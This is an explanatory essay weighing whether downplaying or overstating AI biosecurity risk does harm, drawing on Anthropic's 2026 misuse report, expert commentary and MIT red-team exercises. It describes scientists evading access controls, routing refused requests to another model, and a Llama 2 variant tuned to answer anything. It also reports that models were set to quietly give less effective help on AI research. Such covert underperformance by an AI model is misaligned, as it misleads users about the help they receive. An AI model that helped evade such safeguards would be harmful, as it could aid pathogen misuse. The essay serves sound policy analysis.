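# Do arguments that downplay AI biosecurity risk do harm?

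## What is being argued about, and a recent example

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help with a lot of biology work that used to require a trained scientist. Biologists, AI developers and security specialists disagree about how much this helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon. People also disagree about whether the arguments themselves do harm. Some think public reassurance about AI and biology is harmful because it leads governments and companies to delay safeguards. Others think exaggerated warnings are harmful because they make the public less likely to believe sounder warnings later.

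Both disagreements surfaced in September 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long account of how people had misused Claude. Most of it covers subjects other than biology, such as hacking, surveillance and fraud. The biology section describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research on pathogens or toxins while evading the controls that block users in certain countries.

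### Five cases and a count of 35

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier, a type of automated filter, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

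Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help limited, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. Someone who bought access through a reseller got much more help. Opus 5, a far stronger model, drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the application was explicitly about weakening the virus.

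The remaining two cases concern toxins. One scientist compiled an atlas of venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic concluded from the cases that research groups with ties to states of concern routinely evade its controls, often knowing that their work is dual-use, meaning it can serve medicine or weapons. The company did not claim to have caught anyone making a weapon, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Nor did it take the cases as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

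Anthropic also gave a wider count. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", some with notable dual-use potential. Readers have misread this figure as the number of projects that worried the company. That number is smaller, but nobody outside the company knows by how much, as the physician Céline Gounder pointed out in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), which also collects the most useful expert comments on the affair.

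### What other scientists made of it

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to the Greek news site Dnews in *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He argued that virologists often study mutations that have already appeared in nature, to learn how a virus causes disease or how to treat it. He also complained that Claude can block a question as routine as how the genomes of two Ebola strains compare.

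Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, was more agnostic, telling Gounder that "it is not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want the researchers' publication record, the institution's affiliations and funding, and independent evidence that the country has an active programme. Military involvement is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because armies, including the American one, pay for research on diseases that threaten their troops. The evasion of access controls is harder to interpret. Koblentz said secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists in a blocked country may also evade the controls simply because they want the best tools for their work. He thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme.

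Anthropic had already offered a partial answer by pointing to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If something similar is happening here, Andersen could be right about every experiment and some of them could still serve a weapons programme. But the comparison makes suspicion very hard to dispel, because innocent-looking work is consistent with both ordinary research and a hidden weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and nothing it published would help an outsider tell which explanation is correct.

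Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, raised a different concern. Gounder quotes him crediting Anthropic for catching and publishing the attempts, but complaining that it did so voluntarily, because no American policy requires developers to test their models for biological risks on a national-security scale. His concern applies whether or not these particular scientists meant harm.

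Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared chatbot conversations with Dance for the *New York Times* story *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Chatbots from three companies had given answers that he found alarming, and he thought others too dangerous to share. Dance reports that people in the field know him as something of a Cassandra. His evidence concerns what a chatbot will tell anyone who asks, whereas Andersen and Koblentz were judging five particular scientists, so all three could be right.

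Much of the press went further than Anthropic had. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* opened by saying that scientists were using the models "to create potential biological weapons". Leong (2026), on the technology site HotHardware, was headlined *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, though the article stresses how hard it is to identify intent. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 research efforts as efforts "with potentially concerning activity" and did not mention the ordinary civilian science among them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quoted Anthropic as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic had written those words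 about its laboratory tests of models.

Andersen's view differs much less from what Anthropic actually wrote than from these stories. Someone who had read only the stories would think he was playing down a foiled plot. Whether a remark sounds dismissive depends a good deal on which version of the claim the listener has in mind.

### The size of the risk and the effects of arguing about it

The size of the risk is a separate question from how public arguments about it affect policy and people's ability to judge. Biologists, model testers and intelligence analysts can work on the first question. The second depends on how legislators, companies and ordinary readers respond to what they hear, and expertise in virology is little help in answering it. A critic who accuses dismissive biologists of breeding complacency therefore needs evidence that their arguments have that effect.

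Suppose Andersen is right about the five cases. A legislator who hears that it was all basic research might conclude that rules on access to powerful biological AI can wait. Koblentz firmly warned against inferring a weapons programme from the cases, but he would think waiting was a mistake. According to Dnews, he and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London both want some form of government regulation of who may use such models. A true reassurance would then have had a bad effect, while a headline that overstates the evidence might lead the same legislator to support a worthwhile rule.

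The questions are connected because delaying safeguards does serious harm only if the risk is serious. If it isn't, the safeguards themselves do the harm, for example by keeping virologists from getting an answer about Ebola genomes. So anyone who calls an argument harmful is relying on an estimate of the risk, usually without stating it.

### Uplift, marginal risk and who is asking

Most of the disagreement about the size of the risk is about uplift. Anthropic defines this, for its investigations of misuse, as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". Researchers who study biological risk can't wait for harm to happen before they measure it, so they usually use the word to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet and other tools alone. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question correctly, but a search engine would have produced the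 same answer in ten minutes, the uplift is small, however alarming the transcript looks. Researchers have run trials that make this comparison, with mixed results.

Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. It depends on uplift and on other factors, such as how many people would try. Two people can agree on every number and still leave their audiences with opposite impressions of this risk. In an invented example, one attempt in a thousand succeeds with the internet alone, and three in a thousand succeed with a chatbot. Someone warning about AI can truthfully say that it triples the success rate, while a sceptic can truthfully say that it adds two successes per thousand attempts and that hardly anyone tries.

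Uplift also differs from person to person. In this debate, a novice is someone without laboratory training, as opposed to a trained scientist or a state programme. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, gave the standard explanation of why biological attacks are so rare: most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. The fear is that AI will make novices who want to carry out an attack able to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also quoted by Transformer, worries about renting out intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

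Each of the five September cases involves a trained scientist rather than a novice. Anthropic built its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so the work on toxins passed through it largely unhindered. Anthropic says its tests of models from 2025 showed they were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for current models. People on both sides use evidence about one group to argue about the other, though evidence about experts does little to confirm warnings about novices, and a reassuring result about novices doesn't cover experts.

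Much of the reassurance about novices rests on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by apprenticeship and that is hard to put into written instructions. The argument is that a chatbot can only supply text, which beginners already had. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, disagrees. It lists the replacement of tacit knowledge among the near-term dangers, because a language model can help a user troubleshoot a procedure as well as read about it. This seems to be one of the main points the disagreement depends on. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can respond when the user describes what went wrong, but only experiments can settle how far that substitutes for a supervisor at the bench.

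The debate also covers biological design tools, which are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. The Belfer Center treats the lowering of barriers by language models as the more immediate danger, and AI-assisted pathogen design as a longer-term one with the worst possible consequences of any route it considers. It used to be fair to say that only experts could use design tools, but that is becoming less clear. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have been exploring whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using other software) lower the expertise that such work requires. In the same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an ordinary step in drug development.

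Models that a company runs on its own computers also differ from open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes. Anthropic can ban an account or tighten a filter, but once an open-weight model is out, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports the same worry about biological data, that high-risk datasets can't be recalled once they reach the open web. Other models also affect marginal risk, because one company's refusal reduces risk only to the extent that the best available alternative is less helpful. In the chikungunya case the refused requests went to another model, and Anthropic did not say whether that model answered them. A sceptic can conclude from this that restrictions on Claude achieve little except to obstruct virologists' work. Inglesby's complaint suggests instead that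 every developer needs to be under the same requirement.

### Five ways of arguing that the risk is smaller

People use "downplaying" to describe arguments they disagree with, never their own, and the word suggests that the person making the argument knows better or ought to. In a neutral sense, a downplaying argument is any public argument that AI adds less to biological risk than is claimed, and some of these arguments may well be correct. Overstatement is a claim about the risk that is stronger than the evidence offered for it, as in the more sensational September headlines.

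People who think the risk is smaller argue that the evidence is weak, that the real obstacles lie elsewhere, that existing tools already suffice, that those who warn about the risk have a motive for doing so, or that other threats matter more. These arguments need to be considered separately because different facts would refute them.

An anonymous biologist made the complaint about evidence in *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (Cremieux Recueil, 2026), a guest essay published in June 2026. The essay accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and poor public research. It argues that because all technology is dual-use, the company has to show that the balance of harm and benefit in biology is unusual. A year earlier, and in a much milder tone, Ho and Berg (2025) had asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether developers' tests are much use for judging an amateur's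 chances of making a weapon. They were responding to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, which the company called "precautionary and provisional". Arguments of this kind can show that the danger is unproven, but not that it is low. How much that matters depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which is a question about values as much as about data.

Jason Kelly, of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, offers an example of the claim that the obstacles lie elsewhere. According to the Argentine news site El Destape, he tried out a laboratory directed by the AI model GPT-5. The system failed to take control because the staff refused to hand over the substances it asked for. An obvious reply, from Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is that an AI system could pay somebody to do the work. Kelly's story is good evidence that alert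 staff are a barrier, but much weaker evidence that a contractor who doesn't know what the job is for would be one.

David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models, argues that AI poses no fundamentally new threat. He told El Destape that scientists had argued for decades about whether to publish risky biological research, and that the internet and automatic translation had already made sensitive laboratory methods easier to find. This claim about marginal risk is the most testable of the arguments, because researchers can give some people a chatbot and others only a search engine and compare how well they do. Bellamy also argues that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and technical skill. The two claims are consistent, but either could be wrong even if the other is right. His comparison with the internet is also more persuasive for a chatbot that looks things up than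 for one that drafts a research proposal, including the hypothesis, in an hour.

In September, people were quick to suspect Anthropic's motives. One X user quoted by The National (2026) wrote that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. The point about verification is fair, because Anthropic chose the cases and holds the records. It says it withheld names because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. People who argue this way often add that a company advertises its product by calling it dangerous. That may also be right, and it is a reason to want someone else to check the claim, but it has no bearing on what the product can do.

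The biologist François Belloux thinks biological weapons are a poor choice for anyone who wants to do harm. He told El Destape that they are hard to direct and awkward to handle, and that there are far better ways to kill people, with or without AI. He is probably right about most attackers. But he assumes that an attacker cares about aim and convenience, and the warnings are largely about the rare person who doesn't. Ranking the risk below other threats would also require estimating both how bad the worst case is and how rarely anyone would attempt it.

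## The case that downplaying the risk does harm

People who think these arguments do harm usually say that reassurance makes officials and the public complacent, that it doesn't account for which mistakes a society can correct later, that it keeps circulating after it has stopped being true, or that it gives governments a respectable excuse to wait. All four complaints have good replies, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

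### Complacency

The most direct accusation came in October 2026, in an essay in War on the Rocks, an American magazine about defence and security. Its author, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, wrote that the dismissiveness of certain biologists "fosters a complacency that leaves us vulnerable to AI threats". The two biologists it names are David Bellamy, who told El Destape that AI poses no fundamentally new threat, and Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI systems for designing proteins.

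The author is just as critical of "doomerism", the expectation that a superhuman AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation, and blames it for "unrealistic and destabilizing solutions" such as bombing data centres. Much of the essay is reassuring. The author writes that current tools can't invent a virus from nothing and that nobody can make one without supplies and hands-on training, and cites a trial in which chatbots made no clear difference to how many participants succeeded at laboratory tasks. Quoting only those passages would downplay the risk.

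The author worries about how quickly the design work is getting easier. In 2022 perhaps one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked when made, and by 2025 about half did, so a small team can now make progress that used to be out of its reach. The author fears that the loudest voices on both sides will drown out this middle position, and that governments will then neglect modest steps such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

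Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes weekly essays on risky research for the organisation Biosafety Now, is angrier. He noticed that in the coverage of Anthropic's five cases, people with a background in security or public health tended to see the danger, whereas "academics tended to play it down". He found Kristian Andersen's remark about basic research the most "Zen" of all, given that the United States forbids federal funding for the kind of work proposed on chikungunya. He also complained that none of the scientists interviewed had mentioned that the researchers in all five cases hid who they were.

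That last point is a fair one to put to Andersen. But Wain-Hobson also cites Gregory Koblentz as an example of the same lack of concern. Koblentz did discuss the secrecy, and his caution about inferring a weapons programme is different from being relaxed about one. Wain-Hobson also suspects academics of protecting their freedom to do dangerous experiments, and notes that they defended risky work on bird flu. As with the suspicions about Anthropic's motives, that is only a reason to check what virologists claim.

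Wilke's own words are the best reply to the charge of complacency. Belshaw's admiring blog post, *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, quotes him at length. Wilke accepts that somebody may one day cause harm with an AI-designed agent, but says an attack that kills millions is "not something we need to worry about, at least not for another few decades". He argues that a virus that kills more of its victims generally spreads less well, and that nobody has done the basic experiments from which an AI could learn a way around this. He also calls for early detection of outbreaks, vaccination, research into faster vaccines and new antivirals, and cleaner indoor air.

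Wilke's accuser in War on the Rocks wants much the same, calling the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the "cornerstone of defense" against AI-assisted attacks. A government that followed Wilke's advice exactly would therefore do much of what the essay recommends, but it would probably neglect controls on DNA orders, which the author considers the clearest place to intervene.

The cost of preparing is another reason to doubt that downplaying the risk does harm. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni asks how much the American government should spend on a remote chance of high-tech terrorism when a natural pandemic is far more probable. He grants that an unrestrained model could help with some of the know-how, but thinks that obtaining a suitable pathogen and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles. Junaid Nabi of RAND, whom Mauroni quotes and disagrees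 with, argues that preparing for natural pandemics isn't enough, because it crowds out the monitoring of DNA orders and unusual equipment purchases that might reveal a deliberate attack.

The charge also assumes that people are less worried than they should be. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* claims that public debate is instead skewed towards too much worry, because those who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories and government agencies and don't write about it, which leaves the debate to advocacy groups whose incentives push them towards worst cases. If that is right, a dismissive biologist may bring an over-anxious public closer to what practitioners believe. None of these writers measures how worried legislators or the public are, so the charge that people are complacent remains a guess.

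Wilke's weakest claim is his confident forecast of "another few decades". In the same field, the success rate for designing proteins that stick to a target rose from one in a thousand to one in two within three years. Designing a pandemic is much harder, so this progress doesn't refute him, but it does make such a long forecast hard to justify.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

A government can lift a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but a developer can't take back an open-weight model after finding that it helps people make weapons, and nobody can recall an epidemic. So even someone who thinks the danger is unlikely has a reason to be cautious while the evidence comes in. On this view, arguments that downplay the risk do harm because they make the irreversible choice look safe.

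Biological design tools illustrate the problem. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences. Its developers released it openly, along with the code and technical information others need to build on it. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, notes that openness speeds up discovery but also makes the tools harder to control once they have spread widely. The War on the Rocks author adds that such tools cost a fraction of what a leading chatbot costs to develop. Many groups can therefore build one, and a tool can spread if any one of them publishes it.

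The argument is much weaker for a model that stays on a company's own computers, because the company can change its filters or withdraw the model. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the anonymous biologist's guest essay for Cremieux, opens with such a withdrawal. Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model, went offline in June 2026 after the American government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals.

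The biologist draws a different lesson from this, which leads to the best reply. Anthropic's chief executive had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked for regulation, but got an export control. The essay predicts that alarm about biology will have a similar result, with restrictions that mostly obstruct legitimate researchers. Safeguards are easy to lift in theory, but an official has to be willing to lift them. An official who removes a rule shortly before an outbreak will be blamed for the outbreak, while hardly anyone will blame an official for a vaccine that arrives two years late, even though the deaths of patients in those two years are just as irreversible.

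There is a little evidence that companies correct themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reports that Anthropic had set its new models to give less effective help with certain AI research without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised within days, said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the restriction visible, but it kept the restriction itself. The complaint came from AI researchers, who are numerous, vocal and close to the industry. A small virology laboratory with a similar complaint might have to wait longer for a correction.

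It is hard to argue both, as the biologist's essay does, that AI matters too little to endanger anyone and that restricting it would ruin biology. According to Cremieux Recueil, AI adds little to the risk because the bottleneck in biology is slow physical experimentation, since cells grow at their own pace and trials take years. But if thinking isn't the bottleneck, a virologist who loses access to a chatbot doesn't lose much either. A more careful argument would be that AI saves honest researchers a great deal of time on analysis and writing, while a weapon-maker's hardest problems are practical ones. That may be true, but it needs evidence about both kinds of work.

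Some safeguards are also far more burdensome than others. The Stanford team that used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria first removed viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, and the model still worked for its purpose. Ball reports in *AI is designing viruses* that many researchers want strict regulation of genetic data on dangerous viruses, which would be a considerably greater burden on scientists who study those viruses.

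The irreversibility argument is a strong reason for caution about publishing the parameters of models trained on dangerous data, but a weak objection to someone like Andersen, who complains that a hosted chatbot won't compare two Ebola genomes. If he persuaded Anthropic to relax that filter and turned out to be wrong, the company could restore it.

### Reassurance that has gone out of date

Richard Moulange works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that tacit knowledge used to be a good reason for reassurance but is becoming a steadily worse one. His argument doesn't require anyone to have been careless or dishonest.

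Moulange's main evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio. Test-takers typically see a description or image of a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and must explain why. He reports that human virologists scored about 22 percent on questions within their own specialities, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 percent. He concludes that nobody can still claim tacit knowledge will always be a barrier.

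The test convinced some sceptics, but Moulange still meets biosecurity experts who describe tacit knowledge as a barrier that nobody will ever overcome. When he asks them about the test, they reply, "What's that? I've never heard of it." He worries that these experts are giving decision makers advice that was sound a few years ago but is now out of date.

Written reassurance also goes out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a reassuring research paper that drew on OpenAI's testing and on a safety report for Claude 3, a model from 2024. By April 2025 OpenAI had revised its assessment and concluded that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. The paper may have been accurate about the models it covered, but somebody who cites it today to show that chatbots pose no immediate risk is making a claim about newer models that it didn't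 cover.

Noah Smith, the economist whose warnings provoked Wilke's essay, once downplayed the risk himself. In early 2023 he argued that language models couldn't threaten humanity because all they could do was talk. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he says he was "probably right" about the models of that time, but has since become much more worried about catastrophe. Few writers correct themselves so openly, and the old article stays online even when they do.

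Wain-Hobson thinks the correction will generally come too late. He was responding to Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who had told the *New York Times* that current chatbots don't represent a major change, but that specialised biological models might. Wain-Hobson asks who would know when things had become serious. He says academics would disagree, and those who saw it first "would be accused of exaggerating". Endy can hardly be blamed for this, since he attached a condition to his reassurance. The problem arises when a headline writer or lobbyist repeats the reassurance without the condition.

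Moulange's own caveats are the first reply to the expiry argument. He says that the test can't measure physical skills such as handling a pipette, and that researchers have looked for evidence that AI helps novices and haven't really found it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, went further in his summary of the episode and wrote that AI is "dissolving the barriers" to biological weapons. But a model that can explain why an experiment failed has weakened only one of those barriers.

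Some reassuring arguments also don't depend on how much a chatbot knows. Mauroni's point about obtaining a pathogen and Wilke's point that the basic experiments are missing will become outdated when suppliers or laboratories change, not when a company releases a better model. The War on the Rocks article predicts that automated laboratories will become more common in the 2030s, so these arguments should probably be reviewed around then.

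A sceptic could add that the expiry argument lets someone determined to worry dismiss every reassuring result as old, because there is always a newer model that nobody has finished testing. The sensible response is to put a date and a model on each claim, as Endy more or less did, and to repeat the tests. Someone who does this isn't spreading outdated reassurance, even if his claim turns out to be false for the next model. An expert probably is spreading it if he has made the same remark about tacit knowledge since 2015 and never checked it.

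### Doubt as a way to delay

The last complaint is that governments can treat doubt about the risk as a reason not to regulate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a reasonable-sounding demand for more evidence can prevent that evidence from being produced. They write about AI regulation in general, but one of their examples concerns weapons. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties or created harmful weapons. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

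One objection is that the existing evidence isn't a fair sample of the dangers. Companies disclose what suits them. Researchers, many of whom have taken money from the industry or worked for it, study harms that are easy to measure and neglect the others. An unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The Challenger space shuttle flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped persuade engineers to disregard the warnings. A government that insists on proof will therefore wait longest to act on the risks that are hardest to observe.

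Drawing on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they then describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted biased science and told the press that it was too early to act. The paper reproduces three appeals for caution with the subject blacked out, for readers to guess their origin. The three are hard to tell apart, though one comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the Lofgren letter.

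Casper and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted the risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted highly committal policies. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that the article didn't list. A note later added to the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't specify which.

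The comparison with tobacco works less well for biology. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths, and the US Surgeon General had announced the year before that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor who asked Congress to wait was ignoring strong evidence of harm that had already happened. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI and biological weapons. According to Second Thoughts, the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s was the anthrax letters of 2001, long before chatbots. So the claim that the evidence is too uncertain may well be true about Claude, even though it was false about cigarettes. The guessing game shows that honest and dishonest doubters phrase this claim the same way, which is a good reason not to judge them by their wording.

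The interests don't fully match either. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas Anthropic is among those insisting that its product might be. Andersen and Wilke are biologists who don't speak for an AI company. The comparison better fits someone like Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wants new rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", which could still be the right position.

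Near its end, the paper quotes a closer parallel from Oreskes and Conway, who recall that early research on global warming and the ozone hole "involved predicting damage before it was detected". The predictions gave scientists a reason to look for the damage. People who warn about AI and biology are also predicting damage, but they can't wait to detect it because, as Moulange says of this field, "empirical evidence means there's been an event". They have to rely on tests of models and trials with volunteers instead, and somebody has to make sure that these happen.

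The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. The paper argues that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces information. It lists 15 such process measures, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

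They expect two objections. The first is that developers may find the paperwork burdensome, and the authors reply that the big companies have already promised much of it. But independent assessment of biological risks is a heavier burden than registration, because it needs experts who understand both pathogens and AI. The second objection is that process rules may lead to stricter ones. The authors admit that this happens, but say the stricter rules would follow because the new information had persuaded policymakers. The anonymous biologist, who had just watched a call for careful regulation end in a blunt export order, would find that too optimistic.

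Still, the distinction is a better test of a doubter than resemblance to the tobacco lobby. Someone who says the evidence is weak but supports rules that would improve it can't fairly be accused of delay. Koblentz easily passes this test, because he wants regulation even though he doubts that the five cases reveal a weapons programme. Someone who calls the evidence weak and also opposes every requirement to test and report is harder to defend against that charge.

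The distinction also puts two of the four complaints in conflict. The irreversibility argument supports a ban on publishing certain open-weight models. Such a ban is a substantive rule, and by the standard of Casper and colleagues, thin evidence is a legitimate reason to postpone it. They add that this reason is not necessarily decisive, and the permanence of a release seems a good candidate for what might outweigh it.

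### What has to be true for the case to succeed

The case against downplaying depends on three factual claims, all of which must be true. One is that the reassuring arguments are wrong or outdated, or at least narrower than listeners think. If Wilke is right about the next few decades and his readers understand him correctly, a government that worries less because of him has made no mistake. Studies of how much AI adds to people's abilities provide direct evidence on this claim.

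For these arguments to do harm, policymakers also have to heed them. The War on the Rocks author asserts that dismissive biologists foster complacency but doesn't identify an official who became complacent. Moulange fears that decision makers get outdated advice but doesn't name any either. The closest example is the veto of SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm, in which the governor appealed to the need for evidence. But a politician may cite missing evidence for a decision made for other reasons, and the quotations don't link the veto to anything a biologist said.

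Finally, the delay does harm only if the postponed safeguard would have reduced the risk enough to justify its drawbacks. Critics of downplaying disagree about which safeguards would. The War on the Rocks author doubts that stronger safeguards on leading chatbots would prevent biological threats, and has much more confidence in screening DNA orders. Anyone who shares that view should be very concerned if downplaying the risk delays DNA screening, but hardly concerned if it delays another filter on Claude.

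## The case that overstating the risk does harm and that critics correct it

Warnings that claim more than anyone has shown can also do harm. People may stop believing them, and critics also fear that governments will restrict useful technology on weak evidence or prepare for the wrong kind of attacker. The critics think somebody has to check alarming claims, and that whoever does will probably look complacent to the people who made them.

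### Following the footnotes

In November 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science*, checked every citation bearing on biological weapons in a single policy paper. That paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), argued that some powerful models expected soon would be too risky to release with their parameters, "at least initially". Help with biological weapons was one of the main dangers it described. Richard Moulange, a co-author, now warns that reassurance about tacit knowledge is out of date.

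1a3orn wanted evidence that a model gives people information they couldn't easily get from the internet or a textbook, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making a weapon. The main obstacle to an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. Even with evidence of both, a government would have to weigh the danger against any good the open models might do.

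Some of the footnotes led only to background material. In two of the cited papers, researchers connected GPT-4 to other software so it could plan chemical work, in one case with 17 tools that human experts designed. 1a3orn thought anyone able to set up such a system probably didn't need the chatbot.

Seger and colleagues also cited OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 as showing that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds. 1a3orn found a sentence in the report that described the compounds as publicly available online, and took this as a sign that GPT-4 added little to an internet search. That doesn't quite follow, because a compound can be public even if a way of altering it isn't. But OpenAI hadn't compared GPT-4 with a search engine, so the citation didn't support the claim that GPT-4 added much, either.

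The best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but thought the risk could become real within two or three years, and its chief executive told Congress much the same. 1a3orn accepted this as some evidence, but Anthropic hadn't published the data, so nobody outside the company could tell what "small" meant or whether the experts had spent a comparable time looking for the same information with a search engine.

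That left two pieces by scientists. One was an essay whose author speculated about how chatbots might have helped past weapons programmes. The author left open whether a chatbot teaches such things better than a search engine, and called the risks "still largely speculative". The other piece described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seger and colleagues cited the exercise twice, and elsewhere in their footnotes they cited a statement from a biosecurity meeting that also referred to it. The essay cited the exercise too.

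The case rested on one company's unpublished data and one exercise that had no control group attempting the same task without the chatbot. But a reader who saw half a dozen references would reasonably have assumed that several groups had studied the question and agreed. Authors can easily make this mistake without being dishonest, because each only has to trust the previous one. It is hard to notice without tracing the citations back to their sources, as 1a3orn did, and that takes far longer than adding a footnote.

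### Two exercises at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported the classroom exercise. The paper's senior author was Kevin Esvelt, who later gave the *New York Times* his alarming chatbot conversations. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour asking various chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and explained in outline how scientists obtain them. The paper is based on the groups' own accounts of what they found.

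Nobody attempted laboratory work, and no group worked without chatbots. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise can't distinguish between what they learned from a chatbot and what they could have looked up. The authors acknowledged these limits at the end of the paper, calling it "a qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. They also noted that the students had already heard experts lecture on deliberate pandemics, which makes them poor stand-ins for ordinary beginners.

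The abstract makes a much stronger claim, that the results suggest language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" once scientists have credibly identified them. According to 1a3orn, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, later cited the exercise to support an unqualified statement that systems like ChatGPT can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. Soice and colleagues had good evidence only for a narrower point about safeguards, that the chatbots of early 2023 answered most of these questions without objection.

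Esvelt and a partly different team tried again that autumn in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One version had its normal safeguards. Outside developers had tuned the other to answer anything, for about 200 dollars, and the team had then trained it further on virology papers.

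The participants had to work out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, which the team judged unlikely to cause a pandemic today. They were also told to say, falsely, that they wanted to kill people with it. Future models might have safeguards that reliably detect any dangerous request. The safeguards of 2023 could detect only the crudest ones, so the team used crude requests to simulate those future safeguards. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

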